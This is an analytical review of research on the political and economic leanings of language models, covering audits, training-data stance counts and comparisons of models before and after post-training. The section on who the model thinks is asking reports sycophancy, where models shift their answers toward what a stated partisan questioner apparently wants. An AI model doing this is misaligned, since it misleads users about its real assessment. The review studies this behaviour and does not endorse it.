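A conjoint experiment varies several features of a proposal at once to estimate how much each one matters. Chupilkin (2025) used one in *Left Leaning Models* to test GPT-4o mini on economic policy. He told the model that it was a minister or central bank governor, gave it a proposal with forecasts for seven outcomes, each at one of two levels, and asked for a support score from 0 to 100. The 128 possible combinations of outcomes, across five kinds of policy, made 640 scenarios, and he ran each one 100 times.

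The table shows four of the seven forecasts and how much the higher level changed the score, averaged over the five policies.

| Forecast | Lower level | Higher level | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.5 points above baseline | 2 points above baseline | +2.9 |
| Inequality (Gini, out of 100) | Falls by 2 | Rises by 2 | −14.3 |
| Public debt | Below 60% of GDP | 90% of GDP | −9.0 |
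| Inflation | About 2% | 5% | −7.1 |

Higher unemployment had the largest effect, at −15.9. Four other models were tested only on a fiscal stimulus. They also rated proposals lower if they raised inequality, by 9 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 17 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In the July 2025 version, growth was the least important factor in most scenarios. Chupilkin revised the paper in December, and its abstract now lists high growth, low unemployment and low inequality as the outcomes most models strongly prefer. Both versions report a preference for low inequality, so that finding seems more reliable than the claim that models give little weight to growth.

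The July ranking also depended heavily on the levels he chose. The two inequality forecasts were 4 Gini points apart, while the growth forecasts differed by only 1.5 percentage points. If support changes linearly, one Gini point changed it by about 3.6 points and one percentage point of growth changed it by about 2. Inequality still matters a good deal, but the contrast is much smaller than 14 against 3. The high inequality forecast was also a deterioration, while even the low growth forecast was an improvement. The December version reports that models react more strongly to losses than to gains (loss aversion), which could inflate the apparent importance of inequality.

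Of these audits, Chupilkin's experiment comes closest to testing the choice between equality and efficiency. In his July estimates, GPT-4o mini scored low growth with falling inequality about 11 points higher than high growth with rising inequality. But the Gini coefficient can fall because the poor gain or because the rich lose, so a model that prioritizes only the worst-off might give the same scores. The model was also answering as a minister, and ministers are expected to care about inequality. The experiment had no human respondents for comparison, so it is unclear whether the model's answers are further left than those of real officials.

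### Beliefs about what policies do

Support for a policy may reflect a belief about its effects, as in the earlier minimum-wage example, and that belief may be accurate. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by using questions with published answers. It started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each recording whether one thing raised or lowered another, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. Four language models, without seeing the results, predicted what someone who favours government intervention and someone who favours markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, and in 878 of those the published result matched one of them.

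A model that followed only the evidence should do about equally well whichever side the result supports, provided the questions are equally hard. But 17 of the 20 models did better when the result fitted the pro-intervention view. Average accuracy was 70.3% on those questions and 59.8% on questions where the result fitted the pro-market view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the exceptions, with small gaps in the other direction. When Lee and colleagues matched questions by topic and difficulty, the average gap only fell from 10.5 to 9.5 percentage points. It was 14.7 points for welfare and redistribution, 20.2 for healthcare and 1 for trade.

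The gap is not conclusive, because 57.7% of the 878 results fitted the pro-intervention view. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses on a share g of the questions, choosing the pro-intervention answer with probability p. Its accuracy is 1 − g + gp when that answer is right and 1 − gp when it is wrong, a gap of g(2p − 1). The average accuracies fit g = 0.70 and p = 0.575. So the whole gap is about what one would expect from a model that had learned how often published results favour each side and guessed accordingly. (This ignores answers that fit neither side.)

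The direction of the errors is a better test. A model that guessed in proportion to the published results would make as many errors towards intervention as towards markets. Lee and colleagues subtracted the number of market-leaning errors from the number of intervention-leaning ones and divided by the total number of errors. The result averaged +2.3% for closed models and +7.3% for open-weight ones, and was positive for 15 of the 20 models. This suggests a tilt towards intervention that knowledge of the published results doesn't explain, though the tilt is slight in the closed models.

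This tilt is in the model's beliefs about the effects of policies, not in its values, so a model that overestimates the benefits of welfare programmes could still divide a bonus very unequally.

### Who the model thinks is asking

Chat models tend to agree with the people they talk to, a habit researchers call sycophancy, but auditors usually assume that a model's answers reveal something fixed about it. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether sycophancy affects audit scores, using six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They first gave each model the Political Compass Test, along with 25 questions from a Pew political quiz and 1,540 from Pew polls, without any information about the person asking. All six models leaned left on all three sets of questions. Their Political Compass scores ran from −1.23 to −0.42, and on the poll questions their answers were closer to Democrats'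 than to Republicans' 57 to 63% of the time.

The researchers then added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" to the 500 poll questions that most divided the parties. For 30 of the most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| Person asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | How often the model thought the person wanted the Democratic answer |
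|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The shift towards the conservative was about eight times as large as the shift towards the progressive, measured by Wasserstein distance. Five of the six models also crossed to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test, while GPT-4o moved from −1.12 to −0.50 and stayed left of centre.

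Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models assume an unnamed questioner expects left-wing answers. When they asked models to describe this person, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. However, the models rated the person's politics at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. A model that considers the Democratic answer correct might also assume that a researcher wants the correct answer. A model could also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift.

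There is no single corrected score, but some of their other tests suggest how much of the lean remains. In these, the questioner claimed to be an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing homework. The average distance from Democrats on the 30 questions was 0.26 with no introduction, 0.29 for both the ordinary American and the retiree, and 0.25 for the student, compared with 0.72 for the conservative Republican. The left lean therefore barely changes when the questioner seems to have no party, but with most models it disappears or reverses when the questioner is openly conservative.

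Törnberg and Schimmel did not report economic questions separately, so nobody can tell from their results whether views on taxes shift as easily as views on abortion. Such shifts could also affect Chupilkin's experiment, because his prompt told the models they were answering an academic survey.

### Slant in ordinary answers

Questionnaires are unlike most conversations with a chatbot, so some researchers ask people to judge written answers instead. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But perceptions depend on what readers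 consider neutral, and many of the topics, such as the death penalty and transgender rights, have little to do with distribution.

The Washington Post reused the questions in June 2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, found that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. It endorsed single-payer healthcare and higher taxes on the wealthy. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers, according to The Decoder.

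The test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. A replication later in 2026 removed the restrictions one after another, then dropped questions where few people in one party held the view the test had assigned to that party.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 43% |
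| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No style instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 16% | 0% |

An answer can present both sides and still favour one, so in the replication other AI models also scored the overall position of each answer in the last condition. They placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, but only 11% firmly on the left. They placed 16% of Claude's answers at least somewhat left of centre and none firmly on the left. The format had greatly exaggerated how one-sided the models were, but GPT-5.5 still leaned moderately left.

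### Developers' own tests

Developers mostly test whether a model treats political viewpoints alike. Anthropic's method uses pairs of prompts that approach the same issue from opposite sides, and another model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company as acknowledging that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". eWeek's *Anthropic* reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The scores depend partly on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Llama 4's score changed most when GPT-5 was the grader, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted polite answers that avoided the request. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus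 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults, such as expressing personal political opinions or covering only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Charged liberal questions distorted answers more than charged conservative ones did. This fits the idea that models adapt to the questioner, but not the finding that they adapt mainly to conservatives.

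Both tests measure how a model discusses a dispute but don't require it to allocate anything, so a model could score perfectly on either and still have a strong distributive leaning. For example, it might write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, then split every bonus pool equally when a manager asks for help.

### From "leans left" to "prefers equality"

The evidence shows only that many chat models give left-of-centre answers on economic policy when the questioner's politics aren't stated, and that the models Chupilkin tested respond negatively to forecasts that mention rising inequality. These answers reflect a preference for equal distribution only if they come from a value, that value is equality rather than concern for need or the worst-off, and the models apply it to dividing bonuses and allocating kidneys as well as to tax systems.

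The allocation experiments give reason to doubt the last condition. GPT-5 scored about −1.1 on the Political Compass Test, roughly level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the smaller GPT-5 mini made the lowest offers in the ultimatum game. The comparison is loose because it involves a different version of the model and a different task. A proper test would give many models both an economic questionnaire and a series of allocation tasks, then check whether the models furthest left on taxes also divide resources most equally.

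### Why an audit cannot identify the training stage

If an audit finds that a tuned model supports higher taxes on the rich, the pretraining text, the example answers, the ratings and the written principles could each have produced that answer. The answer could also come from sycophancy, if raters rewarded agreement with the user and the model learned to guess what a questioner wants and did so in the audit.

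Comparing finished models from different companies doesn't show which training stage causes a leaning, because the companies' data, raters and written rules on neutrality all differ. Similarities between models don't show this either. Chupilkin thought they might come from similar training data or from developers' instructions. Schaul found that xAI's Grok, marketed as "anti-woke", and Gab's Arya, which its makers say they built on conservative principles, both gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals or from their outputs. Even if that is right, it doesn't identify the stage, because rivals' outputs can enter either the pretraining text or the example answers. Audits that include base models narrow the possibilities. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, base models' recommendations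 also leaned left, but usually less than those of chat models.

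## What the training text says about redistribution

A few developers have published their training data, so researchers can check whether the text itself favours redistribution, rather than only auditing a finished model's answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for three model families in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and later updated the study to cover Olmo 3. In all six datasets they examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, and more documents supported the welfare state than opposed it.

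That makes pretraining text a plausible source of chat models' support for redistribution. It is much less clear whether pretraining text also affects how a model splits a bonus, because researchers who have changed training text have measured its effects on other things.

### Counting political documents

Four of the six datasets belong to Olmo 3, one each for pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The other two are the pretraining sets of Falcon 2 and Pythia, which are also open models. Ceron and colleagues chose these three families because their pretraining sets do not overlap.

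The largest set is about four terabytes, so the team drew random samples. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection in a single pass through the data. They sampled 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining set and 200,000 from most of the others. The preference set was small enough to process whole. The team left out the mathematics and code portions and removed documents that weren't in English, so the percentages below overstate how much of the complete training data is political.

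Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. Their prompt associated the left with social programmes and regulation, and the right with lower taxes and deregulation. "Neutral" covered centrist writing as well as text with no political content.

| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
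| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2 pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Post-training data therefore contain less political text than pretraining data, but what they do contain is more lopsided.

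The labels are imperfect. On 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, the classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If they missed documents at the same rates in Olmo 3's pretraining set, the labels understate the left-wing skew, and the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be about 2.25 instead of 1.77.

False alarms are harder to assess. The classifiers labelled 14% of the neutral news articles political. Their false alarm rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, since they labelled only 6% of Olmo 3's pretraining sample political. But nearly all of that sample is neutral, so even a 2% false alarm rate would account for about a third of the documents they labelled political. The team tested the classifiers on 145 documents from training data, but none were neutral, so the test could not measure this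 rate. The team expected the next step, which looked for positions on particular issues, to filter out some of the mistakes.

The high ratio in the fine-tuning data probably has little to do with money. Ceron and colleagues found that one common topic in the data has typical words including "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect", which suggests examples that teach a model to handle offensive requests. They also counted 1,509 documents that took a position on civil rights and minority protections in the fine-tuning set of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, compared with 196 on the welfare state and 152 on free markets. Most of the skew in that set therefore concerns discrimination, which a model can oppose without favouring any particular division of goods.

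### Welfare and free markets at each stage

To measure positions on particular issues, the team had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies. Two are close to distribution. "Expanded social welfare state" covers public healthcare, unemployment insurance, pensions and benefits, and "liberal economic policy" covers free markets, deregulation, privatisation and competition. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the stance score is

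(S − O)/(S + O)

The score runs from −1, when every document with a position opposes the policy, to +1, when every one supports it. In the Pile, 971 documents supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed it, for a score of 524/1,418, or about 0.37. On liberal economic policy, 611 were in favour and 1,680 against, for a score of about −0.47. The score excludes documents without a position, so an issue that the text rarely mentions can still have an extreme score.

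Ceron and colleagues compared each of Olmo 3's two post-training datasets, the fine-tuning data and the preference data, with its four pretraining and midtraining datasets combined. All six datasets supported the welfare state and opposed liberal, free-market economic policy. Support for welfare was significantly stronger in both post-training datasets than in the earlier data. Opposition to free-market policy was not significantly stronger in either, and the researchers describe it as the one issue on which the stance is stronger in pretraining text.

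The counts for OLMo 2 give an idea of the size of these differences.

| OLMo 2 dataset | Welfare state, for and against | Score | Liberal economic policy, for and against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,427 and 438 | 0.53 | 681 and 2,134 | −0.52 |
| Midtraining | 1,181 and 624 | 0.31 | 1,082 and 2,567 | −0.41 |
| Fine-tuning | 181 and 15 | 0.85 | 44 and 108 | −0.42 |
| Preference data | 583 and 71 | 0.78 | 195 and 668 | −0.55 |

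Support for welfare is much higher in the post-training text than in the pre-training text, while opposition to free markets is about the same. The fine-tuning score on economic policy comes from only 152 documents and has a margin of error of about ±0.14. If models absorb stances in proportion to their presence in the text, post-training should strengthen their support for welfare more than their opposition to markets.

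Left-leaning text in the preference data may not move the model left. When both the preferred and the rejected answer defend public healthcare, the pair does little to shift the model in that direction. Counting left-leaning documents doesn't separate these pairs from pairs in which only the preferred answer leans left.

GPT-5.4 mini also made mistakes. Its precision was 77% on welfare and 73% on economic policy, so roughly a quarter of the positions it reported were wrong. The human labels used to check it were uncertain too. Two annotators read 200 documents, and their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 for welfare and 0.70 for economic policy. Random errors would pull the scores towards zero, so they can't explain a consistent lean, but errors that favoured one side could.

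Even a classifier that perfectly identified support for the welfare state would not show which principle a text supports. A document may defend state pensions because old people need them, because workers have earned them, or because they are cheaper to run than private ones. The classifier would count all three arguments as support for the welfare state, although they imply different ways to divide a bonus.

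### What the correlation can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' answers. They used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They presented each statement in six wordings under 12 instructions, and each model answered each combination 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged over the statements on an issue to give each model a score between −1 and 1, comparable with the score for the text.

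The models' stances generally favored the welfare state and opposed liberal economic policy. Every version of Olmo 3, from the base model to the final chat model, leaned the same way on each issue, differing only in strength. The base models were less consistent. The Olmo 3 base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four.

| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% interval |
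|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Pretraining | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Midtraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

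The correlations average 0.88. This supports the idea that models copy the balance of opinion in their training text, but less strongly than the average suggests, because each correlation uses only eight points, one per issue, and so has a wide interval. Five of the seven pairings also involve Olmo 3, so the pairings are far from independent.

A high correlation is also easy to get without any copying. A model that took the most left-wing position possible on all eight issues, whatever its training text contained, would still give answers that correlate at 0.90 with the Pile's stance scores. Most of the correlation can therefore come from the text and the model leaning left on the same issues, even if the strength of a model's support for welfare has nothing to do with how many documents favour it.

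The pretraining sets are too similar to reveal which of them influenced a model. RefinedWeb's scores and the Pile's correlate at 0.997. Given Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, its correlation with the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91, although the Pile was not part of its training data. That is higher than the 0.66 for Pythia, which did train on the Pile. (The researchers attribute Pythia's low figure to its many invalid answers.)

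Ceron and colleagues accept that their correlations don't establish cause, and they answer some of the other objections. One is that the language models they used as classifiers have political leanings of their own, so the team also counted news articles by outlet. Of the 94 popular US news sites they used, 74 published more left-leaning than right-leaning articles. These left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of the documents from the 94 sites in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Olmo 3's pretraining set and 79.9% in its midtraining set.

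This supports the direction of the skew, but the check is less independent than it looks because it included only documents that the classifiers had already labelled left or right. The list of outlets also leans left, perhaps because popular American news sites do, so left-leaning outlets would have supplied 79% of the documents even if all 94 had contributed equally.

The three pretraining sets don't overlap, so the skew can't come from a quirk of one dataset that every developer reuses. But they draw on much the same English-language internet, so they can't show what a model would do if the internet had the opposite skew.

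The researchers' best evidence that models follow the training text on individual issues comes from policing and criminal justice, where both the text and most of the models had only weak stances. But the preference data had a clear stance against tougher policing, and the Olmo 3 model trained on them still had a weak one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each training stage passes on the balance of opinion in its data.

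They also conclude that pretraining had already established the match between text and answers, because the correlation rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after fine-tuning. But correlation doesn't measure how strong the stances are, so it would not have changed even if fine-tuning had doubled the strength of every one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes instead, from base and tuned versions of three other model families, that the partisan pattern comes mainly from post-training.

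### Experiments that change the text

Testing whether training text causes a model's leanings requires changing the text and measuring the model again. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* with two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued pretraining each model on six collections of similar size, made up of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. Then they gave the models the Political Compass Test, which has social and economic scales from −10 to 10.

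Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but mostly by small amounts. RoBERTa's economic score changed by an average of 0.90 points after training on news and 0.61 after Reddit. The largest shift was on the social scale, where left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03. The economic scores stayed near the centre even with more text and more passes through it. Feng and colleagues suggest that news covers the economy more, while political discussion on Reddit concentrates on social controversies.

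One of their results suggests that right-wing text isn't always against redistribution. RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on right-leaning Reddit posts written after Donald Trump took office in 2017 than after training on earlier ones. The researchers suspect that the later posts contained more anti-establishment views on the economy.

These models are very small by current standards, and neither had gone through the post-training that makes a chat model. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to how chat models are now trained. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on government-scripted Chinese news articles, then gave it ordinary English-language post-training. For comparison, they did the same with other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and with random Chinese web pages.

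After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answer to a question about Chinese politics was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. So a modest amount of pretraining text can change a model's political answers, and the change can persist through post-training.

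Text about redistribution would probably have a weaker effect per document, because English-language arguments about taxes are abundant and come from thousands of writers who disagree. Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be greatest when an institution produces a lot of consistently phrased text in a language that is rare in the training data. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese, and the effect was strongest when the questions were also in Chinese.

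In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two Qwen3 models on articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. They kept the topics the same by using 52,304 subjects that both encyclopedias cover. They then measured how often each copy accepted arguments from simulated left-wing and right-wing users.

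| Model | Left-wing advantage after Wikipedia | Left-wing advantage after Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.6 points | 0.1 points |

These differences were measured with the user's position held constant. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user opposes the same increase as state overreach. The experiment shows that encyclopedia articles, which are mostly descriptive, can change which political reasoning a model accepts. It does not show whether the model would raise the tax or how it would divide the revenue.

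Researchers have also tried removing text from the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines whether writing about AI in that data affects how well a model behaves. When the researchers had added synthetic documents meant to encourage good behaviour, filtering out other text improved base models only slightly, and most of the gap between filtered and unfiltered models disappeared after post-training.

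Differences in what post-training covered may explain the contrast with the Chinese news experiment. Developers spend a lot of effort on how an assistant behaves, but English-language post-training contains little about Chinese leaders. Examples of dividing goods are probably rare in post-training too. If so, the ways of dividing goods that a model learns in pretraining may last longer than the filtering result suggests. None of these researchers removed arguments about redistribution and then asked a model to allocate anything.

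### Published experiments and everyday sharing

Non-political text about sharing may matter more than political argument. A forum post advising flatmates to split rent by room size and a textbook account of the dictator game would both count as neutral in the study of Olmo 3's data. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents into 100 topics, the largest was casual conversation, with 4,436 documents. Everyday remarks about sharing would mostly fall under that topic, but nobody has counted them.

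There is more evidence about published experiments. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) reports that models could recite the instructions of classic economic games almost perfectly. They could not do this for a less familiar game, and their choices in it differed from people's. We would expect this if human-like play in the famous games came partly from memory. However, these games test how many steps ahead a player thinks, not how much the player shares.

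Text about the ultimatum game may be another source. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), prompts that induced sadness or disgust made most models reject unfair offers more often, as those emotions do in people. The researchers suggest that the training data describe these effects because the game is so widely studied, but they didn't test this. Cook and colleagues warn that a model drawing on the economics literature may be acting "more like an economics student than a simulated agent". They didn't try to separate remembered findings from preferences either.

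*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that behaviour alone can't show whether a model has a real tendency or is repeating published findings, because both may produce the same answers. This applies most clearly to an even split in the dictator game, where a remembered answer and a rule of equality would look identical.

Araujo and Uhlig concluded from the models' explanations that copying the experimental literature played little or no role. These explanations are weak evidence, since a model can use a remembered result without mentioning it. The offers are better evidence. Llama 3.2 and Mistral gave away well over half on average, which matches neither the theoretical prediction of almost nothing nor what people usually offer, so copying can't fully account for their behavior.

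The division problems that Hosseini and Khanna used support the same conclusion. People's answers had been in print since 2007, yet the models rarely proposed the equal outcomes that many people chose. The models either had not learned these answers or did not use them when working out an allocation.

Memory of a single game also can't explain some results from studies of a model's internal activity. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of activity in the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that separates generous from selfish play in the dictator game. They then changed the strength of this pattern while the model played the trust game, in which an investor hands money to a partner who may return some. Strengthening it raised the average investment from 16% to 43% of the available money, and pushing it the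 other way lowered the average to 3%. The model's generosity therefore carries over between games, at least partly. But the trust game is also a textbook experiment, and a tuned model could have learned the pattern at any stage of training.

There is only indirect evidence that models learn everyday sharing norms from training text. Several models stopped sharing when Cook and colleagues described the dictator game as a currency trade. This fits the idea that models learn to split money in the situations where people usually do. It fits equally well with the idea that models share because they remember the game from training text, since the new description also made the game harder to recognise.

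To separate these sources, researchers would need to train several models with the same post-training, removing arguments about redistribution from one model's training text, reports of economic games from another's, and everyday discussions of sharing from a third's. If models split evenly because they recall the reports, removing those reports should change a model's offers in the dictator game but not its answers to an unfamiliar division problem. If they split evenly because of everyday norms, removing the discussions of sharing should change both.

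## Comparisons of models before and after each training stage

Some developers publish checkpoints from the end of each training stage. Researchers can ask the model the same questions before and after a stage and attribute any change in its answers to that stage. Both checkpoints share the same pretraining text, so this comparison avoids many of the differences that make finished models from rival companies hard to compare.

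Comparisons of models' political leanings mostly find a weak or inconsistent left lean in base models and a stronger, more consistent one after post-training. Studies that separate the stages of post-training attribute most of the change to supervised fine-tuning. Very few studies have compared how a model divides money or goods before and after a training stage. The closest experiments used cooperation games, and in them post-training usually made models less willing to pay to benefit other players.

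### Getting an answer from a base model

A serious weakness of this design is that base models often fail to give a clear answer to survey questions, so the researcher has to discard the reply or guess what it means. Tuned models nearly always answer, and the difference in how often they answer can by itself look like a change of view.

Suppose a model supports redistribution in 80% of its meaningful replies and opposes it in 20%, a net lean of 0.6. If only a third of its replies are meaningful and the rest fall on either side at random, its measured lean is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. If fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer every question meaningfully without changing that split, it scores 0.6, and post-training appears to have tripled the lean. A score near zero is even harder to interpret, because it could come from noise or from a model that favours redistribution under some prompts and opposes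 it under others, and neither is the same as having no leaning.

One remedy is to use the model's probabilities instead of its written reply. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gave models multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability of each option's letter as the next token, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. A model that gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2 counts as choosing A 75% of the time. But probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 give the same 75%, and a model with those probabilities would almost certainly have written something else.

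Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, excluded any pair of models in which either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the permitted answers. Their prompts ended with a half-finished line of structured data for the model to complete. When they replaced that line with looser wording, the probability on permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. The filter makes the results more reliable, but it keeps only the base models that already answer reliably in a questionnaire format.

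Researchers can also word the task differently for base and tuned models. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, had nine models write news articles from summaries. They instructed the tuned models to write an article, but gave the base models an opening such as "The following is the 250-word full text of a news article". They compared the slant of each result with the original human article's. The tuned models had a consistent political slant, and the base models differed from them significantly.

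However, using different wording for each version introduces a new difference between them. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues also gave both models in each pair identical prompts, once in plain text and once in the tuned model's chat format, and their main result held both times. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses a single chat format throughout. It starts from base Llama models so that earlier instruction data can't interfere, and interprets only the changes between versions because base models are less fluent in conversation.

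### Political answers before and after tuning

In an influential early comparison, Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from Pew polls and measured how closely each model's answers matched those of 60 groups of Americans. The score is one minus the average Wasserstein distance divided by the largest possible distance, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Group | OpenAI davinci (base) | OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned) | AI21 j1-grande (base) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
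|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

The tuned OpenAI model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did, although the researchers describe a shift towards liberals. The match fell by 0.111 for very conservative people and by 0.053 for liberals, who became the closest group only because the match with the other groups fell further. One likely reason for the overall drop is that the tuned model put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, and no large group of people is that unanimous. AI21's tuned model moved away from conservatives and hardly changed its distance from liberals.

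Tuning also shifted the models towards the views of educated and wealthy people. Liberals and the wealthy may well disagree about taxing the rich, so a shift towards both doesn't show how tuning affected the models' views on redistribution. The companies had published little about their models, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that some of the models they counted as base models may have been instruction-tuned.

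In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had each model vote 100 times in a simulated US presidential election. Before tuning, Mixtral 8×7B gave Biden 47 votes and Donald Trump 53, while Llama 3 70B gave Biden 85 and Trump 15. After tuning, both chose Biden every time. However, all of Llama's votes for Trump came when the prompt listed Trump first, so they probably reflect a tendency to pick the first option. Qwen 1.5 72B chose Biden every time before and after tuning, so the vote could not show any increase in its preference for him.

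Potter and colleagues got a finer measure by asking the same three pairs of models about the candidates' policies on 45 topics and scoring the tone of their written answers with a dictionary of positive and negative words. The base models already leaned towards Biden, and tuning strengthened the lean. When the models were asked simply what the policies were, the average gap in Biden's favour was 0.127 for base models and 0.184 for tuned ones. When they were asked about the policies' negative effects, the gap was 0.012 for base models and 0.117 for tuned ones.

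Neither study reports economic views separately for base and tuned models. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Only a Little to the Left*, using 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic poll. They gave each statement to 11 models in three wordings, one of which reversed its political direction, and with ten different introductions. Each model answered every combination three times.

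Their score is a model's net agreement with right-wing statements minus its net agreement with left-wing ones, divided by two. It runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so a habit of agreeing doesn't push this score to either side, whereas it can when the Political Compass Test is used alone.

The base models all scored around zero. Their tuned versions scored further left in all three open families the researchers tested: Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral. The tuned models leaned left by about the same amount on economic and cultural questions.

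The base models' scores near zero are weak evidence of neutrality, because many of their replies were irrelevant or too unclear to classify, which left wide margins of error. The direction of the lean could also change with the wording that introduced the prompt. The base Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion but strongly right when it said "Please respond". The chat version leaned left even with "Please respond". Tuning seems to have made the lean more consistent as well as stronger.

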